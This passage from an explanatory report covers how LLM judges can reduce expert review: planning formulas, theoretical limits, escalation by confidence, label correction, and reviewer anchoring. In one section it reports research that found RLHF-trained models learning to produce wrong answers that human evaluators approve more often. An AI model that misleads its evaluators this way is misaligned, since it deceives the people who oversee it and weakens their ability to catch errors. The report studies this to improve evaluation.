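The number of reviews depends on how well the judge's ratings predict the experts'. The usual measure is the squared correlation $\rho^2$, which is 0 if the judge's ratings are useless and 1 if they predict the experts' perfectly. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns it into a planning formula. Suppose a team would need $n^*$ expert ratings if it had no judge. If the judge rates $N$ outputs, Kim's formula rearranges to give the number of expert reviews that provides the same precision:

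$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1 - \rho^2\, n^*/N}$$

If the squared correlation between judge and expert ratings is 0.7, a team needs 65 expert reviews and 2,000 judge ratings to match the precision of 200 expert ratings alone. With only 400 judge ratings, it needs 93 reviews. The number of reviews never falls below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60, however many outputs the judge rates.

| Squared correlation | Reviews needed beside 2,000 judge ratings | Minimum with unlimited judge ratings |
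|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

Even a mediocre judge saves some work, so a team doesn't need a minimum level of agreement before using one in this way, but the saving may not be worth the trouble. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. At that level, adding the judge helped about as much as collecting 50% more human ratings.

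The team must estimate the squared correlation from a pilot study before using the formula, and the estimate from a small pilot can be far off. If 50 outputs give an estimate of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.53 and 0.82, assuming the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. If the true value is 0.5, the 65 reviews will be worth about 126 expert ratings instead of 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value.

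Kim's estimator also works when some outputs are more likely to be reviewed than others:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat y_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the expert's rating of output $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is the expert rating predicted from the judge's rating. $\delta_i$ is 1 if an expert reviewed the output and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the output's chance of being reviewed. If a reviewed output had a 5% chance of being chosen, the gap between its two ratings counts 20 times, because it stands for 20 similar outputs. When all outputs have the same chance, this is essentially the gap method.

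Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the chances of selecting each output for review are right. In a planned review, the team sets those chances, so the estimate is valid however inaccurate the judge's ratings are.

Giving outputs unequal chances of review is useful when the judge is better at some tasks than others. In Kim's example, the judge rates 500 outputs in each of two groups, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. Matching 200 expert ratings takes at least 94 reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Reviewing 150 and 45 also works but takes 195 reviews, because most of them are in the group where the judge is already reliable.

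That contrast overstates the value of finding the best split, which matters far less than avoiding a bad one. By Kim's formula, an even split would need about 101 reviews, only about seven more than the best split. Across the cases Kim tried, unequal review rates saved at most 12.9% compared with equal ones.

### When a judge can at most double the expert ratings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, reach a gloomier conclusion. They prove that under certain conditions, a judge's ratings can't be worth more than doubling the number of expert ratings, no matter how many outputs the judge rates. The conditions are:

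- The experts and the judge both give pass/fail ratings.
- The experts rate a random sample of the outputs, and the judge's other ratings also come from a random sample.
- The method of estimation is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average whatever the judge's error rates are.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the generator's outputs are good.

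The proof has two steps. Under the first three conditions, the weighted gap method is the best possible, and it can multiply the value of the expert ratings by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

With the fourth condition, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, so the multiplier can't exceed 2.

To illustrate the limit, suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are good. Under the fourth condition, the judge then makes at least 100 mistakes. If all 100 mistakes are bad outputs that it passes, it catches no bad outputs and its ratings are useless. The most useful judge with 100 mistakes catches all 100 bad outputs but wrongly fails 100 good ones. Even then, only half of its rejections are right, and the multiplier is 1.8.

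A judge that passed every output would agree with the experts exactly as often as the outputs are good. The fourth condition therefore means that the limit applies to any judge that agrees with the experts no more often than this useless one does.

Good judges can fall into this category. In the Zanzibar study, the physicians marked 85.2% of the criteria as met. Two of the three AI judges agreed with them less often than that, and the formula gives low multipliers for all three:

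| Judge | Agreement with physicians | Squared correlation | Highest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 0.15 | 1.2 |

Llama-4 Maverick does not meet the condition for the limit, yet its multiplier is still far below 2. The limit is a best case, as Dorner and colleagues also found in their own tests. On a general knowledge test, the multiplier rose above 2 only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, where experts chose between chatbot answers, it was always below 2.

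A judge that often agrees with experts may still not reduce the number of expert ratings needed. Dorner and colleagues show that this can happen at any level of agreement from 50% up to just below 100%, even when the judge's average rating is correct, because its passes and fails may be unrelated to which outputs are good.

### Does the limit apply to self-rating?

The number of ratings experts must review depends on whether the model is better at spotting bad outputs than at avoiding them. If it passes all its own answers because it repeats its mistakes when rating them, its rate of agreement with the experts equals the share of good answers, and its ratings add no information.

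Real models are less extreme, but the evidence points in that direction. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 21 open models check answers on nine benchmarks with known solutions. They measured how much more often an answer was right if the checker had passed it:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of passed answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}$$

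A gain of zero means the correlation is zero too, so the checker couldn't save the experts any work. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. More accurate models were more likely to pass their own wrong answers. For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-checking was negligible.

Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they write, which leaves little for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check", a sign of this checking, appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

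These were off-the-shelf models, and training a judge on expert ratings could change the result. Dorner and colleagues name two exceptions to their limit: tasks where judging an answer is much easier than producing one, and tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge. If the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the generator, their limit rises from 2 to $2/\varepsilon$. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the generator could multiply the value of expert ratings by up to four.

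Kim's larger savings don't contradict the theorem, because they come only from assuming a better judge. Kim's minimum of $n^*(1-\rho^2)$ reviews and the multiplier of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ express the same result. Kim's example assumes a squared correlation of 0.7, which gives a multiplier of 3.3, whereas the fourth condition rules out any squared correlation above 0.5.

A judge must be very accurate to reach a squared correlation of 0.7. If half the outputs are good and the judge's two error rates are equal, its pass-recall and fail-recall must both be about 92%. If 90% of outputs are good, both must be about 96.5%. A team can test its judge against the fourth condition with the reviews it already has, by comparing the judge's agreement with the experts to the share of outputs the experts passed.

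The judge also becomes less useful as the generator improves. The hospital's judge has a pass-recall of 0.95 and a fail-recall of 0.70, so its multiplier is at most 1.9 when 77% of answers are good, at most 1.4 at 95%, and less than 1.1 at 99%. The fourth condition starts to hold once about 93% of answers are good. After successful training, the team may therefore need almost as many expert ratings as it would without a judge, unless the judge improves too.

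### Rare failures

Averages matter less when the aim is to stop a dangerous answer from reaching a patient. Suppose 1% of 100,000 answers are bad, and the engineers have improved the judge so that it fails 90% of the bad answers while still passing 95% of the good ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 94,050 | 4,950 | 99,000 |
| Bad answers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
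| Total | 94,150 | 5,850 | 100,000 |

The judge caught nine out of ten bad answers but passed the other 100. These are about 0.1% of the passed answers, so if the doctors check 300 passed answers at random, they will find 0.3 bad ones on average. In 73% of such checks, they will find none.

If the doctors review 300 random passed answers and find no bad ones, they can say with 95% confidence only that at most about 1% of all passed answers are bad. If a share $r$ of the passed answers is bad, the chance that all 300 are good is $(1-r)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 1%. In general, finding no failures among $n$ random outputs gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, known as the rule of three.

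For the hospital, 1% of the passed answers would be about 940 bad ones. But 1% of all the answers were bad to begin with. So although the doctors found no bad answers in their check, the judge could still be no better than one that passes everything.

Finding a few bad answers doesn't settle much either. Suppose the doctors have also established that 900 of the rejected answers were really bad. The estimate of fail-recall then depends on how many bad answers turn up among the 300 passed ones:

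| Bad answers found among 300 passed | Estimated number missed | Estimated fail-recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 314 | 74% |
| 2 | 628 | 59% |

The estimate can't equal the true value, 90%, and a single rating changes it by 26 points. This assumes that the doctors never miss a bad answer.

The error-rate correction is just as sensitive to small errors here. With the true error rates, it gives the correct share of good answers, 99%. If the team underestimates pass-recall by one point, at 0.94, the formula gives slightly more than 100%. If the team overestimates it, at 0.96, the estimated share of bad answers more than doubles, to 2.2%. Errors of this size are normal, because an estimate of pass-recall from 300 good answers is typically off by about 1.3 points.

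Reviewing more answers at random helps, but slowly. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 100 missed answers, the doctors would have to check about 2,800 of the answers the judge passed, which would take more than 230 hours at five minutes each. To find all 100, they would have to read nearly everything the judge passed, which is most of the ten months of work the judge was supposed to save them.

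The doctors could spread the work over time. Ten weekly checks of 300 answers with no failures would lower the upper limit from 1% to 0.1%. But this works only if the judge, the generator and the patients' questions stay about the same for all ten weeks. If engineers retrain the generator every month, they can't safely pool checks from before and after the change.

Improving the judge removes far more of these errors than random review does. Raising its fail-recall from 0.90 to 0.91 would stop ten more bad answers, while checking 300 passed answers at random would stop 0.3 on average. The doctors would have to read about 9,400 randomly chosen answers to stop ten. They can catch more bad answers for the same amount of reading only by choosing answers that are more likely to be bad than the average passed answer.

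## Which ratings to send to the experts

In the last example, suppose the engineers can pick out 5,000 doubtful passes that contain 60 of the 100 missed answers. The doctors would then need to read about 830 answers to find ten bad ones, instead of 9,400. Escalating doubtful ratings to experts therefore corrects more errors per hour of expert time than random review, but the reviewed answers no longer represent the rest.

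Suppose the judge has rated ten answers and a doctor has time to review four. The last column shows what the doctor would decide about each one.

| Answer | Judge's verdict | Judge's confidence | Doctor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 99% | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | 98% | Pass |
| 3 | Pass | 97% | Fail |
| 4 | Pass | 96% | Pass |
| 5 | Pass | 95% | Pass |
| 6 | Pass | 92% | Pass |
| 7 | Pass | 70% | Fail |
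| 8 | Pass | 65% | Pass |
| 9 | Pass | 60% | Fail |
| 10 | Fail | 55% | Fail |

The judge is wrong about answers 3, 7 and 9. Experts would find 1.2 of these errors on average by reviewing four ratings at random, and two by reviewing the four ratings with the lowest confidence.

The true share of good answers is 60%, but three ways of estimating it from the escalated reviews all give the wrong figure. The doctor passes one of the four reviewed answers, or 25%. The judge passed three of those four, or 75%, which is 50 points higher than the doctor's rate. Subtracting 50 points from the judge's overall pass rate of 90% gives 40%. Correcting the two errors the doctor found and keeping the judge's other ratings gives 70%, because the error on answer 3 remains.

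The doctor can fix this by also reviewing one of the other six answers, picked at random. That answer had a one in six chance of being picked, so Kim's estimator counts an error on it six times. Five of the six possible picks leave the estimate at 70%, and picking answer 3 lowers it to 10%. The average over all six picks is 60%, which is correct. A single random review gives a poor estimate, but hundreds would give a good one. If the confident ratings have no chance of review, no weighting can remove the bias.

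### Signs that a rating may be wrong

The easiest signal to obtain is the judge's own confidence. Engineers can ask the judge to state it as a number, or they can read the probability the model assigns to its verdict. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) compared both with a third signal, the agreement between repeated ratings. To measure agreement, they gave the judge five versions of the prompt, each with example verdicts from a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities.

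The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct verdict on a pair of chatbot answers had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal would score 50%.

| Signal | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 55.0% | 50.5% | 49.0% |
| Probability of the verdict | 64.2% | 58.1% | 45.7% |
| Five versions of the prompt | 72.3% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

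When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' verdicts in the prompts with random ones, GPT-4 Turbo still scored 70.5%. Most of its gain on this dataset therefore seems to come from prompting it several times in different ways rather than from having it imitate particular annotators.

Newer judges give better signals. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text. On the same measure, JEV's confidence scored 84% when the two answers were written in similar styles and 76% when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. JEV changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs when the answers swapped places, but it had been at least 90% confident in only three of those. So repeating the rating in the other order would have exposed few doubtful verdicts that low confidence hadn't already flagged.

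A large model's confidence isn't necessarily a better guide to when it is wrong. Between 25% and 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors on preference pairs had a confidence of at least 90%, compared with 12–21% of JEV's.

Engineers can also send experts the ratings on which two judges disagree, provided the second judge adds information that the first doesn't. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, call a judge a "copy" if its verdicts don't help to predict the correct label once the other judges' verdicts are known. Engineers can look for copies with a small set of labelled examples before paying for more ratings. On a benchmark about following instructions, a method that chose three or four judges for each type of example was right 73% of the time, compared with 67% for a panel of all seven. On a large set of chatbot comparisons, no second judge added enough to be worth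 using.

### Learning where people disagree with the judge

Engineers can also train a model to predict which of the judge's verdicts people would reject. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) starts with a judge's choices between pairs of answers, and people have checked a few of these choices. An existing reward model turns each pair into a list of numbers describing how the preferred answer differs from the other. A small network learns from the checked pairs to estimate the probability $q$ that people would agree with the judge. For uncertain pairs, AURA then moves $q$ towards the results for similar pairs whose verdicts seem more reliable.

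Next, it selects more pairs for people to check. One part of the selection score is uncertainty:

$$U = 1 - |2q - 1|$$

This is 1 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0.2 when $q$ is 0.9. The score also favours pairs unlike those already checked and pairs that would teach the network more. After several rounds, AURA reverses the judge's verdict wherever $q$ is below 0.5.

On 2,949 coding comparisons, about 101 human checks raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2%, a net gain of about 97 correct verdicts. Correcting the errors among 101 random pairs would have fixed about 36. With Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker judge, about 279 checks raised agreement on 8,884 comparisons from 53.7% to 77.7%, although the result varied by nearly ten points between runs.

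The choice of pairs accounted for little of the improvement. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, agreement rose by 3.3 points with AURA's choices and by 2.8 points with random ones. With an untrained network, it rose by only 1.2 points with AURA's choices and by 2.6 with random ones. Removing the step that passes information between similar pairs had a far larger effect, lowering agreement by ten points. The human verdicts came from public chatbot datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how well AURA would predict doctors' verdicts.

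A related method is for teams whose reviewers have mostly confirmed good verdicts and recorded few bad ones. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, treat the confirmed verdicts as "positive" examples and all the others as unlabelled, which means that they may be right or wrong. The method works as follows:

1. It represents each comparison as a direction from the losing answer to the winning one.
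2. It discards the confirmed examples that are least typical, keeping about half.
3. It matches a fixed share of the unlabelled comparisons to the confirmed ones, keeping the total distance between them as small as possible. The share is the judge's rate of agreement with people on a held-out sample, so the team still needs some reviews that include the judge's mistakes.
4. It reverses the judge's verdict on comparisons that match the confirmed ones poorly.

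With Mistral 7B as the judge, agreement with people rose by 8 to 26 points on all six types of question. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose on four types and fell by less than a point on the other two. With Llemma, a model specialised in mathematics, agreement on mathematics and logic questions fell from 64% to 52%.

The method also depends heavily on the model that turns answers into numbers. Averaged over four judges, agreement rose from 69.4% to 73.9% with the researchers' preferred model. With one alternative, the method reversed every verdict, and agreement fell to 30.6%. It would be safer to have an expert decide the verdicts that the method would reverse.

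### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A team that escalates by confidence has to decide how much confidence is enough. Accepting every verdict with a stated confidence of 90% would work only if such verdicts were right 90% of the time, and judges are often overconfident. Jung and colleagues set the threshold from human ratings instead. The team first chooses the rate of agreement it wants, say 90%, and the risk it will accept of missing that target, say 10%. It then does the following:

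1. People rate a random sample of outputs, called the calibration set. The judge rates the same outputs and records its confidence in each verdict.
2. The team starts with a very high threshold and counts how many verdicts above it disagree with the human ones.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. This is the highest rate at which there would still be a 10% chance of seeing so few disagreements.
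4. If the limit is at most 10%, the team lowers the threshold and repeats steps 2 and 3. At the first failure it stops and uses the last threshold that passed.
5. For new outputs, the team accepts verdicts at or above the threshold and escalates the others.

Here is an example with invented counts:

| Threshold | Verdicts at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
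| 99% | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | Passes |
| 90% | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% | Passes |
| 80% | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% | Fails |

The team would use the 90% threshold. The observed rate at 80% is also below the target, but that could easily be luck.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 500 examples for calibration and a target of 90% agreement. Mistral 7B judged each case first. If its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. If GPT-4's confidence was too low as well, the system gave no verdict. The accepted verdicts met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, compared with 47.5% when GPT-4's threshold was set from the observed agreement rate alone.

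But the system gave no verdict on 44% of the summaries. Rating that share of the 100,000 answers would take the hospital's doctors more than four months of full-time work. The cases without a verdict were also harder for people to judge. In a separate test on chatbot answers, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority answer when the system had given no verdict, compared with 90% when it had. Some escalated ratings may therefore need more than one expert.

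The guarantee assumes that future outputs come from the same source as the calibration set. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chatbots and tested on others, the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. But none of those chatbots had been trained on the judge's ratings, so a team that trains its generator on its judge's ratings would still need a new calibration set for each version of the generator.

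The guarantee also covers only average agreement with the experts, so if 95% of answers are good, a judge that confidently passes every answer can meet a 90% target. A hospital could instead require 99.9% agreement on accepted passes, but it would need about 2,300 accepted passes in the calibration set to reach that target, even if the experts disagreed with none of them.

Li and colleagues applied a similar method to JEV, with GPT-6 Astra as the expert. JEV escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs, and the combined verdicts were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6's alone, at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of questions about correctness, JEV had to escalate 74% of pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy. The team set those thresholds with 100 labelled examples per set. With about that many examples, a cautious limit like the one above cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45%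 to about 5%.

### Correcting the labels used for training

When the ratings are training data, engineers can ask experts to correct the labels that would do the most harm. Label errors can lower the quality of a model's answers. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent trained a model on preferences supplied by ChatGPT. People then preferred the model's answers more often than before, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. ChatGPT had favored answers with better style but often failed to detect wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, its labels matched human labels only 48% of the time.

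The researchers' hybrid method gave ChatGPT the known answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT first sorted responses into right and wrong, then ranked only the right ones by their reasoning. Label accuracy rose from 56% to 80% in mathematics and to 82% on multiple-choice questions. With these labels and some extra training on harmful requests, satisfaction rose by 2.08 points instead of falling. The test had only 240 prompts, so the rise amounts to five more satisfactory answers and the earlier fall to 11 fewer. The hybrid involved no human review of individual ratings, despite its name, but it shows the value of finding the kinds of task on which a judge fails.

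Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked for individual wrong labels. GPT-4o labelled pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on those labels. The researchers then calculated a gap for each pair:

$$\Delta = r(\text{answer GPT-4o preferred}) - r(\text{other answer})$$

A large positive gap means the label fits the patterns the reward model learned from the whole dataset. A small or negative gap means the label fits badly and may be wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next-lowest group to people. The reward model then trains again on the human labels and the labels with larger gaps, and the process repeats.

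On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues report that each of these labels improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for the conversations, and 5.3 times as much for the summaries.

Those figures probably exaggerate the benefit of choosing well. The random version kept all of GPT-4o's other labels, while RLTHF left out many doubtful ones and counted each human label several times. In a smaller test on the conversations, Xu and colleagues removed both steps but still chose which labels people checked. Accuracy after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method and 75.7% with no human labels.

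Ye and Benton tested selection more directly in their story-writing experiment, where Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert. From a pool of about 100 stories, they chose examples for improving the judge's prompt in three ways:

- at random
- by taking the stories whose scores varied most when the judge rated each one ten times
- by taking the stories on which the judge and the expert disagreed most

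Neither targeted method improved the judge more than random choice did, before or after the generator trained on the judge's ratings. Choosing by disagreement should have had an advantage, because it required the expert to rate the whole pool first. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average.

This test covered only prompts, which can hold five to ten full examples, so careful selection might help more when engineers retrain the judge's weights. But AURA's comparison with random checks also found only a small benefit. For training, how engineers use the corrections seems to matter more than which ratings the experts correct. Escalation can still be worthwhile because a doctor who catches a dangerous answer can stop it, even if the judge doesn't improve.

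### Why some reviews must stay random

A judge that has learned the wrong paracetamol limit will confidently pass answers that give that limit. Having it rate the same answer again won't expose the error, and a second judge may make the same one. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three other cheap judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. A model trained to predict the doctors' corrections won't help either if no doctor has ever reviewed such an answer.

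Retraining the judge only on escalated ratings doesn't fix its confident errors, because experts never correct them. Even a confidence threshold that guarantees 90% agreement allows up to one in ten accepted verdicts to be wrong. The threshold can limit the share of confident errors only because people rated a random calibration set that included confident verdicts.

In the hospital example, the doctors could review all 5,000 answers that the judge passed but was unsure about, and catch 60 bad ones. The other 40 would be among the 89,150 answers that the judge passed confidently, where bad answers are too rare for a random check to find.

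Random review can find common errors, though. Suppose that 2,000 of the confident passes give the wrong paracetamol limit. Escalation by confidence would miss them all, but 300 random reviews would find about seven. Each reviewed answer stands for about 297 confident passes, so the doctors could estimate from seven errors that roughly 2,000 answers are wrong, then search for every answer that mentions paracetamol. RLTHF also checks some confident labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. A check of that size would find about two of the 2,000 errors, which the doctors might easily dismiss as isolated slips.

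## When the experts' review fails

All the estimates and corrections in the last two sections assume that the doctors are right. If a doctor passes a dangerous answer, the formulas count it as safe, and the engineers may train the judge to pass others like it. A doctor can make this mistake because seeing the judge's verdict before they decide sways them, or because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

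### Anchoring on the judge's verdict

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own tend to end up close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much AI suggestions change the labels people give. They preregistered their hypotheses and had 410 crowdworkers make more than 7,000 annotations. Most workers read quotes from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID-19 and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

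Some people saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels, either as text below the quote or already highlighted in the form.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

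The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that GPT-4 found. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from changes in the people's labels. For example, the number of quotes that people labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

People who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They adopted most of the suggestions even though they had been told that an AI produced them.

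The themes were open to interpretation, so some people may have accepted a suggestion because it pointed out something they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues also note that experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. But the experiment shows that people's labels can't provide an independent measure of a model if those people saw the model's labels first.

A small calculation shows how this affects a judge. Suppose the hospital's judge is wrong about 20% of answers. The doctors review 200 of its ratings, of which 40 are wrong, and see its verdict each time. If they accept half of the errors, they correct only 20, and the judge appears to be wrong 10% of the time. If $e$ is the judge's true error rate and $a$ is the share of its errors that reviewers accept, then

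$$\text{apparent error rate} = e\,(1-a)$$

Reviewing 2,000 ratings would give the same 10%, with a smaller margin of error around the wrong figure.

The judge would also seem to save more work than it does. If half the answers are good and the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, its squared correlation with the truth is 0.36, but the team would calculate 0.64 from the doctors' reviews. Using Kim's formula, they would conclude that as few as 72 reviews could replace 200 expert ratings, when the real minimum is 128. The 20 errors the doctors accepted would also go back into the judge's training data as confirmed ratings.

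Anchoring increases agreement between reviewers, so measuring agreement doesn't reveal the problem. In the experiment, all five people chose a suggested label almost five times as often when the form had already highlighted it. Thomas and colleagues criticise a related practice in education research, where raters discuss their disagreements until their kappa passes a threshold. The final kappa is then weak evidence that the labels are right.

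In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz, Zendel and colleagues call uncritical approval of an AI's labels the "rubber-stamp effect" and expect it to get worse as reviewers tire. Professionals may be prone to it too. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues cite figures on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. This isn't proof of rubber-stamping, because most of its other ratings may be sound, but officials disagree surprisingly rarely with such a weak predictor.

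### Answers that look right

Even a doctor who never sees the judge's verdict may pass a bad answer because it is convincing, and training on human feedback can make bad answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program. They approved more of the models' outputs after training than before, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

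The researchers then looked at cases where the model had been wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, so their own fail-recall, the share of wrong answers they caught, dropped from 59% to 35%. For programs, the share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead people, but the training rewarded outputs that seemed likely to win approval, including some wrong ones.

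These were 2023 models, and the evaluators were freelancers and students. In the reading task, they also had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is too little time for anyone to read it properly. But the hospital's doctors have only five minutes per answer, and checking a dose against a patient's full record could take longer.

Later results suggest that people catch some kinds of failure more easily than others. Readers easily saw that Liu and colleagues' generator was ignoring its tasks, but human graders missed critical errors that GPT-5 found in olympiad proofs.

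### Mistakes in the experts' own answers

Experts can also make mistakes in their own field. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked leading theoretical physicists for unpublished problems from their own areas, with solutions. A typical problem would take such an expert about a day or less. The researchers at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems, but after going back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In all these cases, the model's answer matched the corrected solution, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

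A larger audit suggests that such errors are common. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six sets of test questions and find the source of each apparent error. Of 308 apparent errors, 194 came from a flawed question or reference solution, 95 from a grader rejecting a correct answer, and 19 from a mistake by the model.

Condensed matter physics researchers wrote the 50 questions in one of the sets, and for 30 of them, the auditors found a fault in the question or its solution. After repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on that set rose from 61% to 87%.

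On four of the six sets, though, the auditors looked only at questions where the graders had rejected all of the model's answers. They could therefore find mistakes that had counted against the model, but not wrong answers that the graders had accepted. The auditors also saw the model's answers, which may have pulled their own judgments toward those answers.

Mistakes like these make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose a doctor's verdicts are right 90% of the time, the judge's are right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on

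$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 14\%$$

of answers. The judge seems to be wrong 14% of the time, when its true error rate is 5%. In about two-thirds of the disagreements, the doctor is the one who is wrong. If the engineers treat every disagreement as a correction, most of these corrections will teach the judge to make a mistake.

A disagreement is therefore better treated as a reason to review the case again, as Meta does by passing such cases to a stronger reviewer. Some of the cases where the doctor and the judge agree also need a second review. Otherwise the team will find the doctors' mistakes that were counted against the judge but miss the errors that both made.

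### Rating before seeing the verdict

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to hide the AI judge's verdict until the expert has given their own, as Meta does with its first reviewers. Agudo and colleagues tested whether the order matters with 150 members of the public. Each person read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. They also saw a fictitious AI system's opinion, which contradicted the evidence in the last case.

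| | Judged before seeing the AI's opinion | Saw the AI's opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Right in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, seeing a wrong opinion first again pulled judgements towards it. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's opinion put the likelihood of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw it first.

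Much of the benefit of judging alone disappeared once people saw the AI's opinion. In the first experiment, people who had judged a case alone then had to confirm or change the AI's assessment of it. Only 43% gave the right answer at that point, compared with 34% of those who had seen the AI's opinion from the start, and this difference could be due to chance. A hospital that uses blind review should therefore evaluate the AI judge against the doctor's first verdict, even if the doctor later changes it.

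The table also shows a drawback of blind review, because people did better with the AI's help when it was right. So a doctor who is trying to stop bad answers may benefit from seeing the judge's rating, but a doctor whose verdicts will be used to evaluate the judge shouldn't see the rating first.

Blind review can also take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two annotators check a model's emotion labels for 40 Polish texts, then label texts without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels. With two annotators and so few texts, a small drop in agreement doesn't rule out that the model's labels strongly influenced the annotators.

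Blind review would still be worth the extra time for the hospital. In the time it takes to do 200 reviews with the judge's verdict visible, the doctors could do about 133 blind ones. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time and the doctors accept half of its errors when they can see its verdict, the blind reviews would put its error rate at about 20%, with a margin of error of ±7 points. The 200 reviews with the verdict visible would put it at 10% ± 4 points, a range that doesn't include the true rate.

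### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues suggest slipping deliberately wrong labels into the reviewers' work and rewarding reviewers who catch them, both to keep reviewers alert and to measure rubber-stamping. They did not test whether this works.

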